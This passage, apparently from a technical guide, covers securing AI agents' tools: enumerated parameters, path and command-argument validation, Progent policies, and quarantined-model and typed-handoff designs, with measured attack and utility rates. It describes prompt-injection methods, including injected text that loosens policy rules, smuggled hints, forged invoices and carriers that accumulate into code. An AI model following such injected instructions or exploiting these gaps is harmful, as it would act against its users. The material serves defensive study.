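An enumerated parameter limits what one call can do, but the results of many calls can accumulate in a carrier such as a file. Suppose a tool adds one character to the end of a file, and its schema permits only letters, digits, punctuation and a line break. In 500 calls, the agent can write any 500-character file made of those characters, even though the schema looks as strict as the one for `run_tests`. If a build system later executes the file, the agent regains everything the developer tried to prevent by removing the free-form string, though more slowly.

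Restricting a parameter to a short list of values doesn't stop an agent from assembling a program over repeated calls. Even a boolean is enough, because every computer file is a sequence of zeros and ones. How much the agent gains by running the program depends on the interpreter, not on the length of the list. For example, Urban Müller's 1993 language Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, so a three-bit enumerated parameter can select any of them. Given unlimited memory, Brainfuck programs can compute anything that other computers can, but they can only read and write characters. An agent that could assemble and run them would gain computation but no access to files or the network.

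The accumulation may be harder to notice than a file that grows by one character at a time. A tool that presses one of a hundred keys has an enumerated parameter, but it works as a shell if a command window is open on the screen. A tool that copies a numbered line from one document to another takes only handles and integers, but it can build a new program from existing lines.

Enumeration therefore works only if the values an agent chooses do not accumulate anywhere that an interpreter reads them as instructions. A graph that records only free-form arguments, like the one for the handbook agent, would miss a tool that breaks this condition, so the designer should also draw an edge from any tool that adds chosen values to a carrier.

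The simplest way to meet the condition is to have each new value replace the old one. A carrier that holds the last *m* choices from a list of *n* values has *n*ᵐ possible contents. If the list has 64 values, keeping only the latest choice gives 64 possibilities, which a person can review, while keeping the last ten gives 64¹⁰, or about a billion billion.

The handbook agent could safely have a tool called `set_layout`, which takes a page handle and one of six approved layout names. Each page would store only its latest layout name, which the build system would use to find a template that a person wrote. Even if the agent set the layouts of 200 pages, the build system would look up each name separately and never join the names into text that it executes. A person would still have to design any new layouts.

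### OWASP's advice and its file writer

OWASP publishes the best-known advice on tool design. Its 2025 list uses "excessive agency" to describe a system that can take damaging actions when a model's output is wrong or manipulated, whatever the cause. Its recommendations include giving an agent as few tools as possible, limiting what each tool does, and avoiding open-ended tools, such as one that runs a shell command or fetches any web address.

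OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition, based partly on records of real incidents. Excessive agency, which was sixth on the list in 2025, is now third, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who is quoted in the announcement. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing firm Citadelo, reports that the recommended measures have changed little and still include avoiding open-ended tools.

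OWASP illustrates the advice with an application that needs to write some output to a file. A developer could give it a shell tool, but the model could then run any other command. OWASP instead recommends a tool that only writes files.

On its own, such a tool is a clear improvement because it cannot start a program and can damage only the files it may change. But a developer can follow OWASP's example exactly, pair the tool with `run_tests` or `build_site`, and still have a tool set that effectively allows general code execution.

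None of the eight measures in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* involves examining what tools can do in combination. Removing unnecessary tools will prevent some combinations, but not those made of tools the agent needs. OWASP's example becomes safe if the server names the file and saves it in a folder that no interpreter uses. The content can then remain free text, which a report-writing application usually needs.

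A related entry on OWASP's list, improper output handling, covers model output that reaches other systems without enough checking. Citadelo reports that it fell from fifth place to tenth. The rankings cover many kinds of applications, so the lower rank doesn't mean that a developer whose agent writes files can neglect what happens to those files afterwards.

### Choosing actions without seeing results

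Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take enumeration further in what they call the action-selector pattern. The developer writes a list of actions, and the model only matches the user's request to one or more of them. Software carries out those actions and sends the results to the user without showing them to the model. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order, direct the customer to their password settings, or direct them to the settings for their payment details.

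The model never receives tool results, so instructions hidden in an order record or a web page cannot affect its choice, and it cannot leak secrets from those sources through its choices. It also cannot copy one tool's output into the next tool's arguments, which removes all the direct edges from the graph. Indirect edges remain, so the developer still has to make sure that no action executes what another has written.

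The user's request can still cause trouble, for example if it includes text pasted from a malicious website, but such text can at most trigger an action on the list. The model may also select the wrong action, and it can't detect the error because it doesn't see the result. Actions that are hard to undo therefore still need the user's confirmation.

When the model fills in an action's arguments, the protection depends on the types of those arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a looser design in which an agent must commit to a set of commands before it reads any files. If it commits to one command for finding files and another for moving them, but their arguments stay open, a hidden instruction in a file could still make the agent look for sensitive documents and put them on a public network drive.

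The action selector pattern greatly reduces flexibility. The researchers considered ten applications and found the pattern applicable to two, the customer service chatbot and an assistant that organises files on a computer. In a stricter version of the chatbot, software compares each request with a list of approved ones and carries it out if it is similar enough to one on the list. This chatbot will refuse reasonable requests that its developers did not foresee.

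The loss is more serious for the file assistant, whose intended tasks include finding all the PDF files related to tax and moving them into a folder. Deciding which files are about tax requires reading them, and this pattern doesn't allow the model to do that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the assistant loses most of the benefit of using a language model for the search, and that whoever designs the predefined commands has to do most of the work.

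The action selector therefore suits requests that a developer can predict and that take one step or a fixed series of steps, such as showing an order, opening a settings page or starting a regular report. It does not suit work in which each step depends on the result of the last. For example, a person could use it to start `run_tests` and then read the report, but a coding agent must itself read the report to know what to change next.

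## What must be checked when an argument has to stay text?

Most agents need at least a few arguments that have to remain free-form strings because the developer can't list every possible value in advance. The handbook agent creates pages whose file names don't exist when the developer writes the schema, searches for whatever phrase a member of staff asks about, and writes messages that describe that week's changes.

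The type "string" guarantees only that an argument is text, so a page name, a shell command and a complete program all satisfy it. A schema can add a pattern that limits which characters may appear, but this does little to restrict what the text means. MITRE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a field for colours. "Boat" passes a character check because it contains only letters, but it isn't a colour.

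### Four steps, in order

A server can check text more thoroughly as follows:

1. Parse the text into a structured value, such as a year, a month and a day, and refuse it if parsing fails.
2. Convert the value to its canonical form, the single spelling that the server uses for each object.
3. Compare the canonical value with an allowlist, which states what is permitted. This can be a list of values or a rule such as "any page in this folder".
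4. Pass the structured value to the code that does the work, and discard the original text.

If the server checks a date but passes the original text to another program, that program parses the text again and may interpret it differently. For example, "03/04/2026" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Passing the date as a value with the day and month labelled avoids this ambiguity.

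A tool has to convert text before comparing it because the same object can be written in many ways. Web software, for instance, often writes special characters as numeric codes. MITRE warns that a server that decodes text after checking it, or decodes it twice, can introduce characters that would have failed the check. It also advises checking values after combining them, since a folder name and a file name may each be acceptable but together point to a forbidden location.

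How much these steps achieve depends on the argument:

| Argument | Structured value | What the server can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | an open file | the file is in a permitted folder | whether it is the right file |
| Search pattern | a list of words | number and length of the words | why the agent wants the results |
| Email address | mailbox and domain | the address is on the staff list | whether this person should get the message |
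| Message body | text | length and character set | what the message means |

The developer can restrict search patterns to a simpler language. Many search tools accept regular expressions, a notation for describing text, but some regular expressions take certain matching engines an extremely long time to process. A tool that accepts only plain words avoids this problem. If the agent needs regular expressions, the developer can use an engine whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

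A server can check little about the text of a message body. MITRE's *CWE-78* gives the example of an email subject line, which may legitimately contain characters that a shell would treat as instructions. Deleting them would change what the user wrote, so the server has to accept the text and make sure that the receiving program treats it as data.

### A file path from start to finish

Suppose the handbook agent may read only files in a folder called `pages`, and it asks for `leave/parental.md`. The server splits the path into names at each slash. It refuses empty names, paths that start from the top of the disk, and characters that no page name needs. It also refuses the name `..`, which means "the folder above", because an agent that knows the handbook's layout doesn't need it.

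Some servers instead simplify the path by deleting each `..` together with the name before it. This can go wrong if the folder contains a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another place on the disk. Suppose `drafts` is a link to an archive elsewhere, and the server receives the path `drafts/../leave.md`. The server simplifies this to `leave.md` and checks that file, which is inside `pages`. If it then opens the original path, the operating system follows the link before moving up from the archive, so it opens a file outside `pages` that the server never checked.

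The operating system can supply the canonical path by following every link, as it does for the repaired Git server. The server then compares this path with the permitted folder's path, one name at a time. Comparing only the opening characters would wrongly allow access to a folder called `pages-private` when the permitted folder is `pages`.

Even a correct comparison can be out of date by the time the server opens the file, because another program or a parallel tool call might have replaced a folder with a link. Combining the check and the opening into a single operation prevents this. Since 2020, Linux has had a system call, `openat2`, that can open a file while refusing any path that leaves a given folder at any point. On other systems, a server that only needs to read can open the file first, check where the open file is, and then read from it without using the path again. This order is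 riskier for writing, because opening a file for writing may erase its contents before the check.

Hard links, which give an existing file a second name, get past these checks because the file does have a name inside the permitted folder. So the developer also has to stop the agent from creating links, including by unpacking an archive that contains them.

The same gap between check and use can affect a whole tool call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that freezes a call before checking it. The software stores each argument as a copy or as a handle to a fixed version of a resource, and refuses the call if it can do neither. Later stages read only what it stored.

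### When text reaches a command line

Many tools work by starting another program. For example, the handbook agent's search tool might run a standard text-search program with the agent's phrase as an argument. This creates two separate risks.

Command injection, the subject of CWE-78, can occur when the server builds the whole command as one string and passes it to a shell. Shells treat some characters as instructions, for example to end one command and begin another. A phrase containing these characters can add a command the developer never wrote.

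In argument injection (CWE-88), the server starts the intended program, but the agent's text adds an option the developer did not intend. This was possible with the Git server's `git_diff` and `git_checkout` tools before they were fixed.

A server can avoid the shell by giving the operating system the program's name and a list of separate arguments. This prevents command injection, as long as the program isn't itself a shell. It also stops a value with spaces from splitting into several arguments, which is one reason MITRE rates the method as highly effective against argument injection. But the program can still treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option. MITRE lists a Python package manager that avoided command injection when it called Git but accepted values like this, which could lead to code execution.

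| Remedy | Command injection | Argument injection |
|---|---|---|
| Call a library function instead of starting a program | prevents it | prevents it |
| Start the program without a shell | prevents it | stops only values that split into several arguments |
| Write all options in the server's code | does not prevent it | does not prevent it alone |
| Put an end-of-options marker before the agent's values | does not prevent it | prevents it if the program supports the marker |
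| Refuse values that begin like options | does not prevent it | prevents it if each value stays one argument |

A library function is the best choice where one exists, because the phrase goes into a parameter that can only be a phrase. The developer should still check whether the library itself starts an external program, as some do.

Otherwise, the server should combine the remaining measures. The end-of-options marker is usually two hyphens, and a program that supports it treats everything after it as a value. Support varies, and Git also uses two hyphens to separate version names from file names. Refusing a leading hyphen works with more programs but blocks some reasonable requests, such as a search for "-5 degrees". If the program can read its input from a file or standard input, the server can supply the phrase there instead of on the command line.

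Parsing alone may not help if the format is too permissive. PHPMailer, a library for sending email, checked that a sender's address was valid before adding it to a mail program's arguments. But the rules for email addresses allow spaces in some positions, so a valid address could still carry extra options, including one that named a program to execute, according to MITRE. The check needed a stricter definition of an address than the official one.

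### Why lists of permitted values hold up better

A denylist names the values a server refuses, and the server accepts everything else. Its author has to foresee every harmful value, every way to spell it, and every feature of the receiving program. For example, if a developer forbids a coding agent from using the usual command for deleting files, the agent can often delete them through an option of another program. MITRE expects a denylist to miss at least one harmful input, especially when the software around it changes. If an update adds a dangerous option, the existing denylist will allow it, but an allowlist of approved options will refuse it.

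Allowlists can contain mistakes too. In one of MITRE's examples, a server accepts file names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, but its developer forgets that a leading hyphen marks an option. MITRE's corrected pattern wrongly rejects a file called `a` because it requires at least two characters. Users soon notice wrong rejections, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to list what is permitted.

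Denylists are still useful for spotting likely attacks. A server can record a suspicious value and alert someone, as long as it uses its allowlist to decide whether to accept the value.

### Rules enforced outside the model

A check inside a tool usually applies to every call, but some limits depend on the customer or the task. Developers can express these as policies that separate software enforces before each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, created a language for such rules. In slightly simplified form, a rule for a banking agent might be:

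```text
allow send_money
  when { recipient in ["landlord", "electricity"] and amount <= 500 }
  fallback return "Choose an approved recipient and at most 500."
  priority 1
```

Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions that can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match text against a pattern. Progent checks higher-priority rules first and, where priorities are equal, applies prohibitions before permissions. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The fallback then ends the session, asks the user, or returns a message to the agent.

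The message helps the agent recover. In one test, an attacker tried to make a medical-records agent delete its database. A hand-written rule blocked every attempt, and the agent then rewrote its code and could still complete the user's task.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends using Cedar, AWS's policy language, to write policies for a gateway between the agent and its tools, in addition to constrained decoding and the server's schema check. A Cedar policy can read a call's arguments and, for example, require a payment to be below an approved amount. Because the policies are separate from the tools, a company can audit or change a limit without releasing new tool code.

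These rules work best on values that already have a clear structure, such as amounts and dates. A rule that a path must begin with `pages/` checks only the text, so a path that satisfies it may still lead outside that directory through a symbolic link. The tool itself therefore has to resolve the path and check where it leads, even if a gateway has already approved the call.

### When a model writes the rules

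Shi and colleagues expect people to write the general rules, such as a ban on deleting the database. Writing new rules for every request would be tedious, so Progent can use a language model for that. The model writes the initial rules from the list of tools and the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, so a malicious web page or email cannot influence those rules.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, messaging and office assistants. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the initial rules, the attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 3.8%.

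Initial rules can be too strict or too loose because the request often leaves out information the agent needs. A user might ask the agent to pay a company whose account number appears only in earlier transactions. Progent therefore lets the model revise the rules during the task. With revisions, utility on the messaging tasks rose from 61.9% to 90.5%, and the attack success rate on the banking tasks fell from 9.7% to 2.8%.

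The revisions also let an attacker influence the rules, because the model reads tool results while revising them. With four weaker models, revisions substantially increased the attack success rate. Even with GPT-4o, injected text that asked for looser rules raised the rate on the banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern and points out that rules written by people are error-prone.

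A revised version of Progent, which *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) summarises, lets the model tighten the rules freely but requires approval to loosen them. The comparison uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. A revision loosens the rules if some call *c* satisfies:

New(*c*) ∧ ¬Old(*c*)

Here, New and Old mean that the new and old rules, respectively, permit the call, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If no such call exists, the revision is safe to accept automatically. If the new rule is looser, the protection depends on whoever approves it, because the solver cannot determine whether the change is justified.

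### The cost in completed tasks

Several groups have measured Progent with rules written by a model. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, compared it with their own defence. They also cite results from AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do as it works. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests it on AgentDojo tasks with both fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence.

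| Reported in | Tasks | Agent's model | Attack success rate, without → with Progent | Utility without attacks, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Hempel and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 11.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| *AutoDojo*, fixed attacks | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% → 1.5% | 63.2% → 57.9% |
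| *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% → 3.6% | 63.2% → 57.9% |
| Hempel and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |

The first row comes from the Progent team's own revised evaluation, in which software approved every request to loosen the rules. Utility falls by between three and about five percentage points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, Progent blocks nearly all the work. The difference probably reflects how much of a task Progent's rules can anticipate, and it makes AgentDojo a poor guide to the utility lost by agents that plan as they go.

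Model-written rules also increased the average task time in the original tests from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went to writing and revising the rules, and checking the calls took about 2 milliseconds.

Rules that people write in advance can be more reliable. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against Progent with manual rules, and that the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks under attack. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, also stopped every attack in its test but reduced utility by 8.3 points.

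It is less clear how much argument rules add beyond removing the tools a task doesn't need. In the *NOMOS* test, removing tools reduced utility by 20.8 points, and 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. But *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) found that the same approach reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5% on 76 AgentDojo tasks with no loss of utility. Its results suggest that choosing the right tools provides much of the benefit, and that rules about arguments and order reduce attack success by a few more points. Argument rules matter most when the task needs a dangerous tool, such as one that sends money, because removing the tool would also prevent the legitimate payment.

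Few attacks on this benchmark succeed against some newer models, even without such rules. In *AutoDojo*, fixed attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time and adaptive attacks 1.8% of the time, without any added defence. The rules would still limit the damage from the model's own mistakes, which these attack rates don't measure.

### Permitted but unwanted

Validation can show that a value is well formed and permitted, but not that the user wants the action. If someone asks the handbook agent to correct the page on parental leave and it overwrites the page on sick leave, the path passes every check. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks for a similar reason. In both, false information persuades the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel, so the traveller gets the wrong one. Shi and colleagues argue that even a person couldn't recognise the deception,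 which is a fair limit on what Progent can do.

Li and colleagues bring the permissions closer to the user's wishes by deriving them from the authenticated request. Each permission has a purpose, a budget and an expiry date, among other limits, and nothing the model writes can extend it. Utility fell by at most three points across their full benchmarks. However, the version they tested could restore some calls that one of its checks had blocked, so their formal guarantees do not fully cover that version.

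A user may also let a document determine the important decision, for example by telling an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. Hempel and colleagues found that the adaptive attacks that still succeeded against their own system exploited tasks of this kind. Refusing every action that their policy could not clear would have been impractical, because it cut utility from 85.1% to 42.7%. If a rule accepts any account number, the agent can pay a forged bill. Restricting payments to known suppliers' accounts stops this if the forger uses a new account, but it also blocks a genuine new supplier until a person adds the account to the list.

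## What does an agent lose when untrusted text reaches it only as numbers and fixed choices?

An agent pays a forged bill because it reads the bill before it chooses whom to pay, and a check on the arguments comes after that choice. This is possible because a language model is itself an interpreter. It may act on any sentence in its context, including one in a tool's result, whereas a build system executes only certain files. `read_file` changes nothing on its own, but the text it returns can lead an agent to use its other tools, even without a shell or database engine to execute that text.

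Untrusted text can cause harm even when it contains no instructions. In what Kim and colleagues call data injection, the text contains only false or harmful information, which the agent uses while trying to help. For example, a phishing link in a news article can end up in the summary that a user asked the agent to email. A defence that blocks instructions may still let such information through.

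### Text that the acting model never sees

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent between two models. The privileged model has the tools and receives only trusted input, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

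Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply. These names are called opaque variables, and the privileged model never receives the text they stand for.

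An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, or fill it with a message meant to trick the user, but it can't reach the tools. The drawback is that the privileged model can't base decisions on the email's contents. For example, it can forward a meeting request without seeing it, but it can't find out whether an email contains one. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it complicates the software and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. He allowed an exception for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on.

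*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops that exception in a system called FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides only the untrusted parts in variables. To check whether any of three emails contains a meeting request, the privileged model gets a boolean from the quarantined model and reads only that. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into another variable, which the privileged model passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. The paper also ranks types by how much information they can hold, so a developer can let an untrusted boolean, which carries at most one bit from the outside text, influence an important action and still refuse an untrusted string.

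FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The policies in the table block certain actions if untrusted text has influenced the agent's decision to take them, or if they would send private data to people who aren't allowed to see it.

| Environment | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Utility of ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
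| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent once the researchers corrected the benchmark's misjudged cases. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies, and 16 more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. With GPT-4o, it still completed about 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. Hiding text from an agent can also change its decisions. In one task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious payment. The agent couldn't see the payment descriptions, so it judged one payment suspicious by its size alone and changed the password.

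These figures measure only the labels and opaque variables. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so they didn't measure what an agent can do with only booleans and enumerated values.

### Four types that cannot hold a sentence

*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) makes such values the main channel. In its method, type-directed privilege separation, a quarantined agent may read anything but may pass on only integers, floating-point numbers (which can have a fractional part), booleans, and enumerated values, either singly or combined in a record or an array. Any other text has to stay in an opaque variable.

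The reasoning is that an attacker can select a number or a fixed choice but can't use them to write a sentence. A fixed choice may contain words, but the developer chose them.

A structured format alone doesn't give the same protection. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes two agents that communicate through summaries in JSON, a format that divides data into named fields. Some of these fields accepted free text, and injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries.

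### What a bug report becomes

Jacob and colleagues' most elaborate design is for an agent that fixes bugs in a software project. Anyone can submit a bug report to a public project, so the privileged agent never reads the report. It receives a handoff with the fields below. The last column gives the most information each field can carry in a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each.

| Field | Type | Meaning | Most information |
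|---|---|---|---|
| `bug_category` | enumerated | one of 52 kinds of bug, such as an infinite loop | 5.7 bits |
| `fix_scope` | enumerated | a small local fix, a fix in several places, or a complex fix | 1.6 bits |
| `file_index` | integer | a file's position in a sorted list of the project's files | 11.0 bits |
| `role` | enumerated | one of 8 reasons the code matters, such as being the suspected source of the bug | 3.0 bits |
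| `start_line` | integer | first line of the relevant code | 10.0 bits |
| `end_line` | integer | last line of the relevant code | 10.0 bits |

The last four fields describe one region of code, and the handoff contains an array of such regions. Software numbers the project's files before the run and later replaces each number with the matching path, so the quarantined agent never writes a file name.

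A planning agent then reads the handoff, explores a clean copy of the project and writes three possible plans. It can write them in free text because it hasn't seen the bug report. A third model, the judge, compares the plans in pairs. It sees the bug report and the quarantined agent's last reasoning steps and attempted fix. Since an injection could mislead the judge, it is allowed to return only the number of the best plan. The privileged agent receives that plan and the handoff, and repairs another clean copy of the project using an ordinary shell.

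### Three studies

Jacob and colleagues compared agents with and without this protection on three kinds of work.

| Work | Test | Model | Utility, without → with protection | Attack success rate, without → with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 instructions, five trials each | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 100 pairs of people | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
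| Fixing bugs | 180 tasks | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping agent searched WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products, for an item with the features and price the user wanted. The quarantined agent scored each customer review for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product. The privileged agent received the median scores and the number of reviews. In the attack, one review of the right product contained instructions to leave the page and buy something else. A result counted only if it occurred in at least three of the five trials.

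For the scheduling study, the researchers generated one-week calendars for 200 simulated people and paired them up. The quarantined agent turned the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots the developer had defined in advance. It put the meeting description in an opaque variable. A malicious correspondent asked for the user's calendar entries, and an attack succeeded if a marker phrase from those entries appeared in the agent's emails.

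The bug-fixing tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real reports from open-source projects, with tests that check each repair. The attack added a request for an unrelated file to the end of each report.

The agent lost no measurable utility in shopping or scheduling, where the protected version was ahead by three instructions out of 500 and one pair out of 100. In bug fixing, the number of tasks it solved fell by about a third, from 123 to 81.

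### Why only the bug fixer lost work

Scheduling suits this method well because the decision depends almost entirely on times, which a list of slots can express fully. The shopping result is weaker evidence. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. But the benchmark scores a purchase by whether the product matches the request, so an agent that learned nothing useful from the reviews could do just as well. The agent also read the rest of each product page as ordinary text, so the design doesn't protect it from a dishonest seller's description.

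Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss in bug fixing to the importance of the report's natural language. The handoff can show where a bug probably is and what kind of bug it is, but it has no field for what the program should do instead. For example, a user might report that a payroll program rounds half-days of leave down when company policy is to round them up. The handoff might describe a small calculation error in lines 40 to 52 of a file. The privileged agent would find code there that rounds down correctly, and nothing to show that it should round up.

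A developer has to foresee each kind of fact that a report might contain. They could add an enumerated field for the direction of rounding, but the next report may concern the order of names in a list. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on 52 separate tasks to settle on their fields, and they suggest automating that work.

### How much fits in a handoff

The two fields that describe the whole bug carry at most 7.3 bits, and the judge's choice among three plans adds 1.6. In the example project, each code region adds about 33.9 bits. With *r* regions, the bug report can therefore influence the privileged agent through at most:

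8.9 + 33.9 × *r* bits

Five regions bring the total to about 178 bits, the capacity of about 27 characters of free text. With 19 regions, the handoff can carry about as much as a 100-character message.

The number of regions thus matters far more than the length of the category list. In the bug-fixing design, the quarantined agent chooses how many regions to list, so a malicious report could cause it to list hundreds. The developer should cap the number in software that the quarantined agent can't influence.

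Integers need limits too, because the method permits any integer, and one with thousands of digits can encode a long document. In this handoff, software can refuse a file number that isn't in the list or a line number beyond the end of the file.

High capacity alone doesn't make an attack likely to work. The privileged model would have to decode the line numbers as text and then obey that text, although nothing in its own instructions suggests doing so. Jacob and colleagues consider this impossible because, they argue, numbers can't convey a command. That is probably right for a few small numbers in fields with clear meanings, but less certain for a long array, since language models can decode simple number codes. Their experiments don't settle this because each study used one fixed injection, written in ordinary language and not designed to pass through the handoff.

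### False answers of the right type

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the quarantined agent pass on irrelevant information to mislead the privileged agent. They say this is arguably different from prompt injection, but it can still do harm. A malicious report might identify a working password check as the source of a bug. The privileged agent, which has a shell and permission to edit the project, might then weaken the check while trying to fix it. The researchers would not have counted this as a successful attack, because they looked only for the unrelated file.

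Even a yes-or-no answer can cause harm. Willison describes another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is one of this month's invoices. The agent then sends the chosen files to the accounts department, including any forged invoice for which the model returned "yes".

*L3M* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, describes a similar design for sorting bug reports. A quarantined model with no access to the project or the network answers a question such as whether a report describes a new fault in a certain component. Software converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats failures and unexpected replies as "unclear". Each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, provided its timing reveals nothing more. *L3M* notes that this limits how much a page can influence the answer, "not whether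 the answer is right".

Combining sources can give some protection against false answers. The shopping agent's median score barely changes if one review out of twenty is malicious, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can set it. A bug report usually has a single author, so there are no other sources to combine, and the privileged agent has to check the handoff against the code and allow for the possibility that there is no bug.

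### Keeping the quarantine closed

The quarantined agent should receive the untrusted text and as little private data as possible. Jacob and colleagues place no limit on what it may read, because it doesn't choose the privileged agent's actions, but it can still leak secrets through its answers. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, presents a mathematical model of designs with a privileged and a quarantined agent. In it, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined agent's answer, but the attacker decides how, and the answer can depend on everything that agent receives. For instance, if the quarantined scheduling agent could read the user's calendar, an injection could make it encode a private entry in its choice of time slots. The privileged agent might then repeat some of those slots in its reply to the attacker.

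Some tasks require disclosure. An agent that proposes meeting times has to reveal when the user is free, and the scheduling study did not count this as a leak. Dongol's definition of security also allows it, because the definition compares an agent with a version of itself that never obeys untrusted text and counts only what an injection reveals beyond what genuine requests could reveal.

Quarantined agents with tools need a further barrier. Willison's quarantined model had no tools, but the quarantined agent for bug reports explores the project and attempts a fix, so a malicious report can make it run commands. The researchers ran their agents in isolated containers, which restrict a program's access to the rest of the computer, and gave the privileged agent a clean copy of the project. If the two agents shared a folder, the quarantined agent could leave instructions there for the privileged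 agent to read, and the restricted types would not stop them.

The scheduling design contains a carrier of this kind. When two people agree on a time, the privileged agent adds the meeting to the calendar, and software fills in the description from the opaque variable. The privileged agent doesn't see the description then, but it can read the calendar, so the outsider's description may enter its context as ordinary text when the user next asks for a meeting. The study wouldn't reveal this because each test covered only one meeting. To prevent it, the developer could keep the description marked as untrusted and show the privileged agent only the times of existing events.

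### Allowing a little text back in

No independent group seems to have repeated the three studies. The closest follow-up, *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), comes from some of the same Berkeley researchers and replaces the typed handoff with short messages in ordinary language. An "Explore Agent" reads the bug report and follows the progress of a "Safe Agent", which has the shell but no access to the report. At each step, the Explore Agent may send a hint of up to 100 characters. Because it has access to what the Safe Agent has already tried, it only has to supply what is missing for the next step. For the payroll bug, it could write that half-days should round up.

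The researchers tested 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5.2. An unprotected agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, the agent with hints fixed 62.5%, and an agent that received nothing from the report fixed none. The tasks differ somewhat from those in the earlier study, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the last result suggests that the numbers and categories in the typed handoff conveyed a lot, and that the handoff's 45.0% might have been close to zero without them.

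The hints make it possible again for an injected sentence to get through. Twin Agent blocks or shortens hints that exceed the length limit and uses a language model to look for suspicious ones. Beyond that, it assumes that short injections rarely persuade strong models. Fixed attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against Twin Agent. Hu and colleagues then used a language model to develop malicious hints over 100 rounds, and added text to the bug reports that made the Explore Agent copy those hints.

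These attacks succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded, so they regard the original successes as random. Even random successes are a risk for a public project, where an attacker can submit many reports. Hu and colleagues say that any success rate above zero is a security failure and that their design has no formal guarantee. The design also costs about twice as much to run as the unprotected agent.

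Each hint is limited to 100 characters, which can carry up to about 657 bits, but the Safe Agent can receive another hint at every step. Over ten steps, the report's author could influence the agent through as much text as a 1,000-character message, though the detector examines each piece.

The designer of a bug-fixing agent can use typed values and lose about a third of the completed tasks, or use short text and accept a small, uncertain risk of injection. Both designs let the privileged agent keep its shell, so a destructive command it writes by mistake will still run.

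## How do parameterised queries confine a data agent, and what do they cost it?

A data agent uses a database to answer questions such as which region sold the most last quarter. The database engine interprets SQL, the standard language for databases, which can delete records as well as look them up. Some engines can also start other programs.

A parameterised query is SQL that the developer writes in advance, with placeholders for the agent to fill with values. Web developers have long used the same method to handle text that visitors type into forms.

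### One query, two ways to send it

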